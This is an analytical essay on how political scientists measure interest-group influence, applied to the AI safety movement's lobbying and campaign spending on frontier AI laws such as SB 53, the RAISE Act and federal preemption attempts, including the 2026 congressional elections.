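# Measuring the political influence of AI safety advocacy with the methods of interest group research

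## What counts as political influence, and who are the AI safety advocates?

Political scientists who study interest groups define influence as the difference a group makes to a public decision. To them, an interest group is any organisation that tries to shape policy without standing for office, such as a trade association, a charity or a single company. The AI safety movement, a recent arrival among such groups, consists of the organisations, funders and individuals who press for policy to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as humans losing control of AI systems or someone using them to make a biological weapon. Much of its effort has gone into frontier AI laws, which place duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. The decisions best suited to testing its influence are SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024; California's later SB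 53; New York's RAISE Act; Illinois's SB 315; and the repeated federal attempts to override state AI laws.

Supporters and opponents of the movement both credit it with considerable power. Brad Carson of Public First, a network of campaign committees, claimed that pressure from those committees had led OpenAI to distance itself from the main industry-backed committee, according to an article on the website of the advocacy group Encode AI. Wang (2026), a critic, alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for a slowdown in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for a Stanford student newspaper. Both have a reason to make the movement look strong, and neither account shows what would have happened without it.

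### Influence, success and access

That missing comparison is the core of the definition. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) treats influence as a causal relation, in which an actor's preferences must be part of the reason a decision came out as it did. In *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, Dür and De Bièvre (2008) describe influence spatially. Each group has an ideal point, the policy it would choose if it could decide alone, and it has influence when it brings the outcome closer to that point.

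Suppose that the possible policies on an issue lie along a line from 0 (no regulation) to 100 (very strict regulation). Write *p* for the group's ideal point, *x* for the policy that the legislature adopts, and *x₀* for the policy that it would have adopted without the group. Then

influence = |*x₀* − *p*| − |*x* − *p*|

which is the distance by which the group pulled the outcome towards itself. Zero means that the group changed nothing, and a negative number means that its campaign backfired. A researcher can look up *x* and, with some trouble, estimate *p*. Nobody ever observes *x₀*.

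"Without the group" has to mean that the group does not exist, not merely that it stays quiet. In Dür's example of European farm policy, the European Commission probably anticipates how the farm lobbies will react before it proposes any reform, so the lobbies may have little left to ask for. Comparing a year in which they lobbied little with one in which they lobbied heavily would miss this influence.

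Lobbying success differs from influence because a group succeeds whenever it gets an outcome it prefers, whether or not its own efforts contributed. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, count an actor as gaining when a decision moves policy closer to the actor's ideal point than it would be without a decision. In the notation above, they replace the unobservable *x₀* with the policy that applies if nothing passes, which is usually the existing law. This makes success much easier to measure, but it also counts groups that were merely lucky. For example, in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation, as Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes*. A small group that had only sent one letter to one senator opposing the moratorium would count as completely successful, even though the vote would have gone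 the same way without it.

A group can also have influence and still lose. Suppose a trade association wants no regulation (*p* = 0) in a place that currently has none. The legislature would have passed a law at 90, but the association's lobbying brings it down to 50. The association has failed, because it is 50 points worse off than before, but its influence is 40 points. Cases like this may be common. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall examined the positions of 1,043 organisations and firms on 112 disputed issues in European legislation. Business was less successful than citizen groups, because most proposals added regulation that firms opposed, and firms could usually only limit their losses.

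The three political scientists claim only to have measured success, but they add that if luck were all that mattered, success should not vary systematically with the type of actor. That defence seems weak to me, because a whole category of groups can be lucky at once. By their own explanation, citizen groups often win because they want what the Commission already wants.

Activity and access are even further from influence, though they are the easiest to count. Halpin and Fraussen (2017), in *Conceptualising the policy engagement of interest groups*, separate contact that a group can initiate freely, such as a written submission to a committee, from contact that a policymaker has to grant, such as a seat on a closed advisory body. Only the second kind is access, and it depends on the group having something the policymaker wants, such as expertise or a large membership. Researchers often use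 access as a proxy for influence, but the conference paper *Does Access Lead to Influence?* identifies a problem with this: policymakers may both grant access and yield to groups they believe to be powerful. Perceived power would then be a confounder, a factor that affects both access and influence and makes one look like the cause of the other.

Groups can also be active without succeeding, or succeed with little activity. Fortune (2026) reported that committees favouring AI safety rules spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who lost a congressional primary in June 2026. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) draws on a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. The paper interprets this as structural power,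 meaning that governments tend to favour economically important interests without being prompted. However, the data are the leaders' own perceptions, and some of these organisations may have wanted what governments were going to do anyway.

### Why the difference is hard to observe

Dür identified three obstacles to measuring influence, and the AI safety movement runs into all of them.

Influence travels through several channels. A group can lobby policymakers directly, campaign to change public opinion, or help choose who the policymakers are. Firms have another channel, because officials may accommodate them out of concern about where they will invest. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), a critical account of two safety groups, shows how a group can combine these channels. In Utah, Encode AI registered lobbyists, gave $10,000 to Republican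 state representative Doug Fiefia's campaign, and used a poll it had commissioned in a mass-texting campaign to voters. A researcher who looked only at the lobbying register would miss most of this. Fiefia introduced a safety bill days after the donation, which the article presents as part of a pattern. But the timing would look the same if Encode had chosen a legislator who already planned to introduce the bill. The other group, the Secure AI Project, spoke of "inbound interest" from elected officials.

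Counteractive lobbying, in which groups work to cancel out each other's efforts, can also hide influence. Two opposed groups of equal strength can each have a large effect but leave the outcome unchanged, so that both appear powerless. A group will also look more influential than it is if public opinion favors its position, and less influential than it is if public opinion opposes it.

The last obstacle is timing, because groups can shape which problems reach the agenda, what the final decision says, or how officials carry it out. Dür imagines a researcher who watches a European directive pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups had no effect, when they had shaped the text before the Commission published it. *The lobbying success of citizen and economic groups*, based on surveys of Danish and British groups, found that success in setting the agenda and success in shaping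 decisions were related but distinct. A movement that helps to write bills may have most of its influence early in the process.

Dür sorted the methods for measuring influence into three approaches. Preference attainment compares outcomes with what each group wanted. It can detect influence that nobody observed, but other causes are hard to rule out, so it tends to overestimate influence. Process tracing follows one case step by step from a group's actions to the outcome, testing a causal explanation against evidence for each link. It tends to underestimate influence, because missing evidence can be mistaken for a lack of influence. In the attributed influence approach, researchers ask the groups themselves, their peers or outside experts to judge the groups' influence, usually in a survey. This covers every channel of influence at once, but it measures a group's reputation for influence.

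Dür advised combining methods so that one method's overestimate might offset another's underestimate. This is sensible, but nobody knows how large either error is in a given case, and Dür conceded that it is unclear what a researcher should do when two methods disagree.

### Who belongs to the movement

To use any of these methods, a researcher has to name the actor whose influence is being measured. The AI safety movement has a fairly clear core. In *the flood*, an essay on money in AI policy, Leicht counts "only a handful of advocacy organisations" in the movement's Washington wing. Encode AI, which the activist Sneha Revanur founded in 2020, and the Secure AI Project, led by Nick Beckstead, work largely on state legislation. The Future of Life Institute is best known for a 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. ControlAI,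 which began in Britain, lobbies legislators to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Justen, whose employer receives Coefficient money, puts its spending on AI risk since 2016 at more than $530 million, including research as well as advocacy. Coefficient grew out of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out from evidence and reasoning how to do the most good. Justen traces a second strand of AI safety to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the online forum LessWrong, and describes long-running and sometimes bitter disagreements between the two strands. The field is small, and staff move between its organizations. Beckstead, for example, spent seven years at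 Open Philanthropy.

Campaign committees joined the movement more recently. Public First runs one for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. Its funding makes it harder to say who belongs to the movement. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the politics of AI, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm.

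### Where the boundary is in dispute

Safety-minded employees of AI companies are one group that is hard to classify. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to start at Anthropic in mid-November (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith 2025). A list of movement members based on employer would have included him in October and dropped him in November, regardless of his beliefs. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had made the same move in January 2025.

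Anthropic is harder to classify. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, largely out of concern about safety, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. Its political opponents treat it as part of the movement, or even as its leader. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort to cast Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the face of AI "doomerism". Many in the movement disagree. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community." On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, more than 100 protesters, including a former Anthropic researcher, stood outside its headquarters.

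The disagreement extends to policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged a leaked draft bill from Anthropic to be "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. Some critics go further and regard warnings about AI risk as a corporate strategy from the start. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that experts with no company ties are just as worried. He cited a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The survey is good evidence that the concern is widespread outside the companies, but it provides little evidence about whose lobbying changes laws.

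Populist critics of the AI industry pose the opposite problem, since they often side with the movement on a vote but for different reasons. Gage describes them as believing that the trouble is who controls AI, rather than the technology itself. Their committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, draw on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. The news outlet Transformer's campaign finance tracker nevertheless lists both committees as "pro-safety", along with Public First. Some writers want to redraw the movement's boundaries from within. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that "humanists" should take over leadership from effective altruists.

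These disputes have numerical consequences. Of the nine general-election candidates whom Gage names as having Public First's support in November 2026, five won. The two populist committees opposed ten different candidates, and all ten lost. With the narrow boundary, then, the movement got the result it wanted in 5 races out of 9, or 56%. With the "pro-safety" label as the boundary, it did so in 15 out of 19, or 79%. Nothing about the elections differs between the two figures. (Neither is a measure of influence: most of the populists' targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.)

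The choice of whom to count as part of the movement affects every term in the formula for influence. If Anthropic is included, the movement has the resources of a trillion-dollar company, but its ideal point on federal override becomes hard to state because its members want different things. If Anthropic is excluded, its support for a bill becomes another possible explanation for why the bill passed. Including the populists also changes *x₀*, because the comparison is then with a world that lacks them too.

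Political scientists can avoid part of this difficulty by speaking of a "side", meaning all the actors who want the same outcome on an issue, whether or not they coordinate. On the 2025 moratorium, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren were on the same side as the safety groups, though nobody would call either of them a member of the movement. For studying the movement itself, the narrow boundary is more useful. It includes the advocacy groups, their philanthropic funders and the Public First committees, with a note about where the committees' money came from. A researcher who starts with the narrow boundary can add Anthropic or the populists later and see what changes, but one who starts with the wide boundary cannot tell how much of the influence belongs to each.

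## Do groups with more money win?

Everyone on the same side of a policy fight gets the same result, so the outcome should depend on how much the whole side can spend. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) applied this idea to 98 issues in US federal policy. They found that the richer side was hardly more likely to win, though this does not show that money is wasted in politics.

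### How the study worked

The five political scientists wanted a sample of what lobbyists ordinarily do, whereas earlier studies of money in politics tended to pick one prominent fight or a handful of recorded votes. They drew organisations at random from the reports that lobbying groups must file with Congress, giving a higher chance to those that filed more. They then asked an in-house lobbyist at each organisation to name the federal issue they had worked on most recently. An issue that occupied hundreds of groups was therefore much more likely to enter the sample than one that occupied two. The sample included both President Clinton's proposal for permanent trade relations with China and a dispute about paying clinical social workers in nursing facilities.

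Baumgartner's team held 315 interviews with lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, according to his lecture slides, *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (2008). The interviewers asked who else was playing a major part in each issue and what each of those advocates wanted. The team identified 2,221 advocates, about 40% of them government officials, and sorted them into 214 sides. Most issues had just two sides, one seeking a particular change and one defending existing policy. The team followed every issue for four years.

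In *Does Money Buy Power?*, Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) looked up each organisation's lobbying spending, campaign contributions, membership, and budget or sales. They also counted its lobbyists, including those who had recently left government. They scored each side's lobbying success, not its influence: 2 if it got what it wanted, 1 if it got part of it, and 0 if it got nothing.

Policy did not change on 68 of the 98 issues in the first two years, and after four years it had still not changed on 58 of the 98 (59%). Where policy did change, it usually changed a lot. The team rated 27 of the 40 changes as significant and 13 as modest.

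### What they found

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two quantities have no tendency to rise and fall together. For individual organisations, the correlations between six kinds of resources and four measures of success all fell between −.04 and .08. For whole sides, a combined index of resources correlated with success at .08 after both two and four years.

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. By this measure, resources account for less than 1% of the difference between winning and losing. In their synopsis of the book, Baumgartner and colleagues give a more cautious figure of under 5%. Caution is reasonable because of sampling error. With 214 sides, a true correlation of about .2 could easily show up as .08, and a correlation of .2 would mean that resources account for 4% of the difference.

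The team also compared the sides on each issue directly, asking how often the side with more of a given resource got its way. These are the figures from Baumgartner's slides:

| Resource | How often the side with more of it won | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| High-level government allies (White House, party leaders in Congress) | 78% | 23 |
| Lobbyists who had recently been officials | 63% | 35 |
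| Mid-level government allies (such as committee chairs) | 60% | 48 |
| Business finances | 53% | 34 |
| Lobbying spending | 52% | 58 |
| Campaign contributions | 50% | 58 |
| Finances of associations | 50% | 58 |
| Number of members | 50% | 58 |

The side with more spending or more contributions won about half the time. Leech and colleagues reported similar figures for those two rows in the 2007 paper, 52% and 47%. The top row changed much more. The side with more high-level allies won 14 of 31 issues (45%) in the 2007 paper, but 18 of 23 a year later. Dropping ties cannot increase the number of wins, so the team must also have revised some of the underlying codes. The finding about money is therefore more robust than the finding about high-level allies.

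Baumgartner and colleagues did find an effect of money when they controlled for other factors in a statistical model. They ranked sides by their resources relative to their opponents'. Moving from the 20th percentile to the 80th raised a defender's chance of keeping existing policy for two years from 76% to 94%, and a challenger's chance of winning some change from 17% to 32%. After four years the effect had weakened for defenders and disappeared for challengers. The president's position mattered more. Defenders had an 88% chance of success over two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and 29% if it was.

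Organised groups were active on both sides of 80 issues, and one side had far more resources than the other on only 19 of them. Challengers had the large advantage on 12 of these, and policy changed on 5 of the 12 (42%). Policy changed on 26 of the 61 issues where neither side had a large advantage (43%). Having far more resources therefore made no visible difference to challengers' success over four years. It may have helped defenders, who kept existing policy on 6 of the 7 issues where they had the large advantage, but 7 cases are too few to be sure.

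### Why money and outcomes come apart

Baumgartner's explanation begins with the past. Suppose that policy is simply the product of the power of the groups concerned, plus chance events (*E*):

policy = power + *E*

Over any period, it follows that

change in policy = change in power + *E*

If the balance of power stays the same for a few years, the first term on the right is zero and policy moves only by chance. Rich groups would then win about half of the new fights, even if they had shaped the policy in dispute. Baumgartner and colleagues give student loans as an example. Banks charged fees on federally guaranteed loans, and they kept this arrangement in one Congress after another without needing to win anything new.

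Rich and poor groups also lobby together. In a campaign to abolish a 3% federal tax on telephone bills, phone companies paid for everything, while consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations lent their names. Across the study, the correlation between an organisation's resources and those of its allies ranged from .05 to .31, depending on the resource. Allies win or lose together, so these mixed alliances weaken the correlation between a group's wealth and its success.

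The five political scientists thought this mixing was their most striking result on resources, but it explains less than they suggest. It cannot account for the weak result for whole sides, because the researchers had already added up the resources of everyone on each side. *Advocates and Interest Representation in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2010) also found that a single type of interest, such as business or citizen groups, dominated 80% of the sides in the same data. Both findings can be true, since a side made up of businesses may include large and small ones. But alliances like the one on the telephone tax were unusual.

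A better explanation for whole sides is that money attracts opposing money. Across the 80 contested issues, the resources in favour of change correlated at .44 with those against it. Opponents of the China trade bill had the help of the House Democratic leadership's vote-counting operation, but they lost because the supporters had the White House, three former presidents and a large part of American business. Comparing two well-known groups can also make a fight look more unequal than it is. In a dispute over generic AIDS drugs for Africa, the activist group ACT UP, which had no paid staff, faced the trade association of the large drug companies, but other citizen groups joined ACT UP and closed much of the gap. Congress dropped the proposal, and President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order.

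Money also helps little if nobody in power has time for an issue. The telephone tax campaign had funds, public support and no organised opponents, and the House passed its bill with only two votes against. But Senate leaders had other priorities, and the session ran out. By the next Congress the budget surplus had gone, which ended the campaign's chances. Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues reported in *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* (2008) that more than a third of challengers named a lack of attention or support as an obstacle, compared with 17% of defenders.

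Defenders usually welcome neglect of an issue, which is one source of status quo bias, the tendency of political systems to leave existing policy in place. A bill also has to get past committees, party leaders, two chambers and a president, and its opponents need to stop it only once. Defenders can also do less work. In the 2008 paper, 23% of them had drafted legislative language, compared with 48% of challengers. Defenders only need to raise doubts about cost or side effects, while challengers have to make a positive case, and 45% of defenders relied entirely on negative arguments. Defenders also nearly always form a single side, while on 22 of the 98 issues, those who wanted change were working against one another.

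### What a weak correlation can hide

Counteractive lobbying could hide even a large effect of money. If every extra $1 million raised a side's chance of winning by ten percentage points, but its opponents always matched its spending, both sides would still have a 50% chance however much they spent. Yet a side that stopped spending would become less likely to win. Real opponents match each other much less exactly (the correlation was .44), so counteractive lobbying can be only part of the explanation.

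The team's measure of resources also pushes the correlation towards zero. It counts everything an organisation spent on lobbying in six months, across all its issues. A bank that spent millions fighting over taxes and almost nothing on the rules for credit unions would look equally rich in both disputes. For most organisations no better data exist, because disclosure reports do not break spending down by issue. Still, the study is better evidence of whether rich organisations win than of whether spending more on an issue helps to win it.

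Every organisation in the sample was already a major player on its issue. Corporations and trade and professional associations together spent 12 times as much on lobbying as citizen groups did, according to UNC Endeavors, a research magazine of the University of North Carolina. Drutman (2010), in *Lobbying Yields Nothing?*, argued that groups may need money to take part at all. If so, comparing only the groups that had enough to take part will miss most of money's effect. The sample also leaves out proposals that seemed too hopeless for any lobbyist to work on, and some of those may be hopeless because rich groups would defeat them.

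Drutman also objected that 40% is "an astonishing success rate" given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington. But 40% is roughly the share of issues on which policy changed, not the share of lobbyists who succeeded. On the other 60% of issues, the lobbyists defending existing policy got what they wanted. Some of the changes were also defeats for well-funded lobbies. Oil refiners, for example, failed to stop a rule that cut the sulphur allowed in petrol by 90%.

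Four years may be too short to see small advantages add up. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) describes a feedback in which past victories give the biggest groups both a reason to keep spending and something to protect. This would help reconcile the weak results on single issues with the political scientist Martin Gilens's finding that a select few interests tend to get the policies they prefer. A longer follow-up could test for this feedback. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues went back to the 98 issues to ask whether the winners were still winning and whether business had gained on citizen groups. Their abstract does not report the answers.

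Money may also help a side win by attracting government allies. In *Partners in Advocacy*, Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) used the same data to study why officials take the lead on some issues and sit out others. They concluded that officials respond to the resources and prominent names on a whole side rather than those of any individual group. Heike Klüver, who studies lobbying in the European Union, likewise found that a lobbying camp's combined resources matter more than those of one group. If money helps a side recruit a committee chair, and the chair gets the bill passed, then treating money and allies as separate resources understates the effect of money. But officials prefer to join sides that they expect to win, so some of those high-level allies may have been drawn by a side's good prospects instead of causing its success.

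The effect of money also seems to depend on whether a group faces opposition. *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) found that business was less likely than citizen interests to reach its goals when it faced opposition. On the relatively rare issues where nobody opposed it, business did much better than other unopposed groups. The kind of opponent may also matter. In the original book, business beat labour unions on 9 of 11 issues, but won only 9 of 16 when it stood alone against coalitions that included citizen groups. These numbers are small, and the two sets of issues may differ in other ways.

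### AI safety groups as challengers and defenders

The AI safety movement is a challenger when it asks a legislature to place new duties on AI developers, who avoid those duties if nothing passes. When Congress considers overriding state AI laws, the movement is defending existing policy, and the companies that want an override have to win enough votes. In the study's two-year figures, a defender at the 20th percentile of resources (76%) fared far better than a challenger at the 80th (32%).

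This affects how much credit the movement should get for different victories. Even a poorly funded defence can be expected to get a result like the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 against the moratorium on state AI regulation. The passage of SB 53 in California is less expected, so it is a more promising place to look for influence. The comparison is rough, because the study covers only federal policy around the year 2000, and a state legislature under one party's control may have much less status quo bias than Congress. The defensive position is also not always secure. If a president campaigns actively for an override, the relevant figure is closer to 29%.

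People close to the movement have drawn strategic lessons from this research. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 80% confidence to the view that well-resourced groups are no more or less likely to succeed than their poorer opponents, and 70% to the view that a dollar spent against a proposal has more effect than a dollar spent for one. The study only weakly supports the second claim. The same improvement in relative resources raised a defender's chances by 18 percentage points and a challenger's by 15, but the underlying estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ.

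One explanation for the study's result fits AI badly. Baumgartner's equation assumes that earlier fights have already settled policy at a point that reflects each group's power. That is plausible for student loans or the telephone tax, which dated from 1898. But before 2025, American law had hardly any rules specific to frontier AI models, so past lobbying had settled little. When policy is first being made, power could affect outcomes more directly, and money might matter more than it did on the 98 issues. AI companies did start with a status quo that favored them, but they had not needed to lobby for it.

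A small movement might also have influence just by taking part. If business does best where nobody opposes it, the first few organisations to contest an issue could make more difference than a large later increase in their budgets. Histories of major policy changes give this some support. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *What it takes to be a major player in policymaking* (2014), historians mostly credit well-known groups that developed ideas, wrote legislation or took a public lead, and seldom mention one side having much more money. But historians rely on records that prominent groups leave behind, and may overlook quieter ones.

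### The 2026 elections

AI money was most visible in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, the main industry-backed network of campaign committees, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. Its main opponent was Public First. Committees concerned with AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the tracker Tech Influence Watch, which Stan cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

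Published totals vary because they count different things. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) used federal records to arrive at $50.7 million in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, but this covers only the two main networks and only the primaries. A total for money raised would be different again. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. If it received the full $100 million, it spent about $80 million, which is more than Tech Influence Watch counted for every AI committee combined, so a good part of the money went to something other than those 68 seats, such as staff, state races or issue advertising. Some of Anthropic's money is also missing from the election totals because the company gave it to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

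The most expensive contest was Alex Bores's Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of these figures. The $19 million that Fortune reported for Bores's supporters presumably includes other committees.) Bores came second even though his side spent more. Leading the Future kept one of the RAISE Act's authors out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is unclear whether he would vote for lighter regulation.

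In the general election, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. In the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either camp supported lost.

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and a national swing that large confounds the effect of the AI money, so the results are weak evidence for Public First's claim that they were "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Leading the Future and Public First wanted opposite things from Congress, yet Republicans backed by each group lost, as one would expect if voters were choosing by party and the AI money made little difference. But the results would look much the same if the money had been worth a few points to every candidate who received it, as long as the swing was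 bigger. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would have to compare the Republicans who received AI money with similar Republicans who did not.

There is little data for that comparison because the committees mostly avoided close races in the autumn. Only 5% of the direct spending that Sledge analysed went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, most of it on safe seats. A candidate in a safe seat wins with or without help, so such spending improves a committee's win record but isn't evidence that the money affected the result.

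The spending may still have been sensible. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that groups often give to legislators who already agree with them, or who control what reaches a vote, as a kind of insurance. Spending heavily against a candidate can work in a similar way. Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that raised a large fund to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones from both parties. If some legislators now avoid sponsoring AI bills because they remember the $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores, the money has had an influence that can't be measured by counting seats.

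## How is preference attainment scored?

Most researchers who study lobbying score policy outcomes, because election results reveal little about who shapes policy. Their usual method is preference attainment, which compares a policy outcome with what each group said it wanted. Vannoni (2016), in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, wrote that the method had "monopolised" recent research. Baumgartner's team used a coarse version, giving each side a score of 0, 1 or 2. Spatial scoring, which is finer, places every group's preferred policy and the resulting policy on a line and measures the distances between them.

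### From a proposal to a set of positions

The researcher starts by choosing issues. A whole bill is usually too broad to count as one issue, because a group may win on one clause and lose on another. For a study of EU lobbying, Dür and colleagues randomly selected 70 European Commission legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010, leaving out nearly all those with little press coverage. They then interviewed Commission officials who had worked on the proposals and split the proposals into 112 issues, each with positions that could be placed along a single line.

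One issue was the noise from car tyres on the road. The official first named the two groups that were furthest apart, whose positions set the ends of the scale. Tyre and car manufacturers, at 0, wanted no tightening of the existing limits. Environmental groups, at 100, wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres. The official then placed the other groups and the EU institutions on the same scale, followed by the final law, which set limits of 70 to 74 decibels depending on the width of the tyre. The official judged the law to be three quarters of the way towards the environmental groups' position, so the outcome was 75.

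The reversion point came last. It is the policy that applies if no new decision is made. For tyre noise it was 0, because the old limits would have stayed in force. The reversion point is usually existing law, but if a subsidy or a temporary ban is about to expire, the reversion point is having no subsidy or ban.

The most extreme groups set the ends of the scale, so everyone's score depends on who those groups are. Suppose another group had entered the tyre dispute and asked for a reduction twice as large. That group would be at 100, the environmental groups would move to 50 and the law to 37.5, so the environmental groups would seem to have gained half as much from the same law. Dür and colleagues partly guarded against this by repeating their analysis with a cruder score, which recorded only whether a group had won more than five points, lost more than five, or done neither. Citizen groups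 still did better, with 65% winning compared with 39% of business groups.

### One law, two winners

As before, write *p* for a group's ideal point and *x* for the policy that the legislature adopts. Write *r* for the reversion point. The simplest score is the distance between what the group wanted and what it got:

distance = |*x* − *p*|

A smaller distance means more success. The alternative is to measure how far the decision moved policy towards the group, starting from the reversion point:

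gain = |*r* − *p*| − |*x* − *p*|

The gain is positive if the group is better off than if nothing had passed, and negative if it is worse off.

Suppose a state is debating an AI bill and has no existing rules, so the reversion point is 0. Advocates want a law at 80, industry wants one at 10, and the legislature passes one at 30.

| | Wanted | Distance from the law | Gain from the reversion point |
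|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates | 80 | 80 − 30 = 50 | 80 − 50 = 30 |
| Industry | 10 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 10 − 20 = −10 |

Industry did better on distance, which measures how well the new law suits each party, because the law is 20 points from industry's ideal and 50 from the advocates'. The advocates did better on gain, which measures whom the decision helped, because they are 30 points better off than without the law and industry is 10 points worse off. Someone who reported only one of these measures could name either party as the winner, depending on which measure they chose.

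*Measuring lobbying success spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) compared several scores using simulations and the data on the 112 EU issues. It found that assessments of success depended on whether the score included a reversion point. The EU data contain a real case like the example above. On the typical issue, business groups were closer to the final law than citizen groups were, but citizen groups gained 25 points on average while business lost 2. A researcher who used distance could have concluded from the same interviews that business lobbying in the EU usually succeeds.

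Bernhagen and his co-authors also concluded that it makes little difference how a score takes the reversion point into account, but their results support this only for some variants. Squaring the distances instead of using absolute values gave nearly identical scores, with a correlation of .97. When they expressed improvement as a fraction instead of a difference, the correlation between the two versions was only .54. One possible fraction divides a group's gain by its starting distance. In the example, the advocates got 30/80, or 38%, of the change they wanted, while industry lost 10/10, or 100%. A group with modest demands can therefore look like a total winner or a total loser after a small change. The fraction is also undefined for a group whose ideal point is the reversion point, because the starting distance is zero. This was true of 36% of the business groups in the EU data.

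### How researchers find the positions

Interviews depend on the memory and judgement of officials who were involved in the dispute. Dür and colleagues checked 251 of the officials' estimates of groups' positions against position papers the groups had sent to the Commission. Two people independently coded the papers on a three-point scale, and their coding agreed closely with the interviews (.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This is reassuring about the groups' positions, but the check did not cover the placing of outcomes and reversion points, which every score also depends on.

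Hand coding, in which people read documents and assign each passage to a category, can also serve as the main method. It captures meaning well, but it is slow, and coders do not always agree with one another. Klüver (2009), in *Interest group influence on EU policy-making*, faced 5,161 submissions to Commission consultations, and used a text-scaling program called Wordfish instead. Wordfish estimates positions from how often each text uses each word. It models the number of times that word *j* should appear in text *i* as

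expected count = exp(*αᵢ* + *ψⱼ* + *βⱼωᵢ*)

where *αᵢ* allows for the length of the text and *ψⱼ* for how common the word is. The position of the group that wrote the text is *ωᵢ*, and *βⱼ* is a weight for how strongly the word distinguishes one end of the scale from the other. The program starts with only the word counts and finds the values of the other terms that fit them best. If the word "burden" had a weight of 0.5, for example, a group at position 1 would use it about 2.7 times as often as a group at position −1 in a text of the same length.

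The texts need a good deal of preparation. Klüver removed off-topic passages, numbers, currencies and very common words. Klüver also removed any questions that groups had copied from the Commission, because these would have made a group seem closer to the Commission than it was.

Wordfish gives every issue the same average position and spread, so distances cannot be compared across issues. Klüver therefore used simpler measures of success, such as whether the Commission moved towards a group between its consultation draft and its final proposal. By this measure, 50% of cause groups (which defend a principle, such as environmental protection) and 52% of sectional groups (which represent a part of society, such as farmers) succeeded across the first 15 proposals. Because the baseline is the Commission's draft rather than the reversion point, a group that opposed any regulation would count as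 successful if the Commission proposed a slightly weaker version of its draft. In a larger analysis of 2,696 interest groups, Klüver's *The Power of Information* attributed success to the information that a whole coalition supplied rather than to what any single group did.

Counting words misses a lot about policy positions. "We support mandatory audits" and "we oppose mandatory audits" differ by only one word. Taking out the numbers would remove most of the tyre-noise dispute, which was about decibels, or of an argument over the size of a fine. Groups may also choose different words for reasons unrelated to policy, so a law firm and an association of engineers could want the same rule but describe it differently. Pritoni, in *How To Measure Interest Group Influence*, adds that the technique is unreliable for short texts and legal language, which makes it a poor fit for the clauses of a bill.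 Klüver replies that Wordfish estimates correlate highly with hand-coded ones, so the errors may be small when the texts are suitable.

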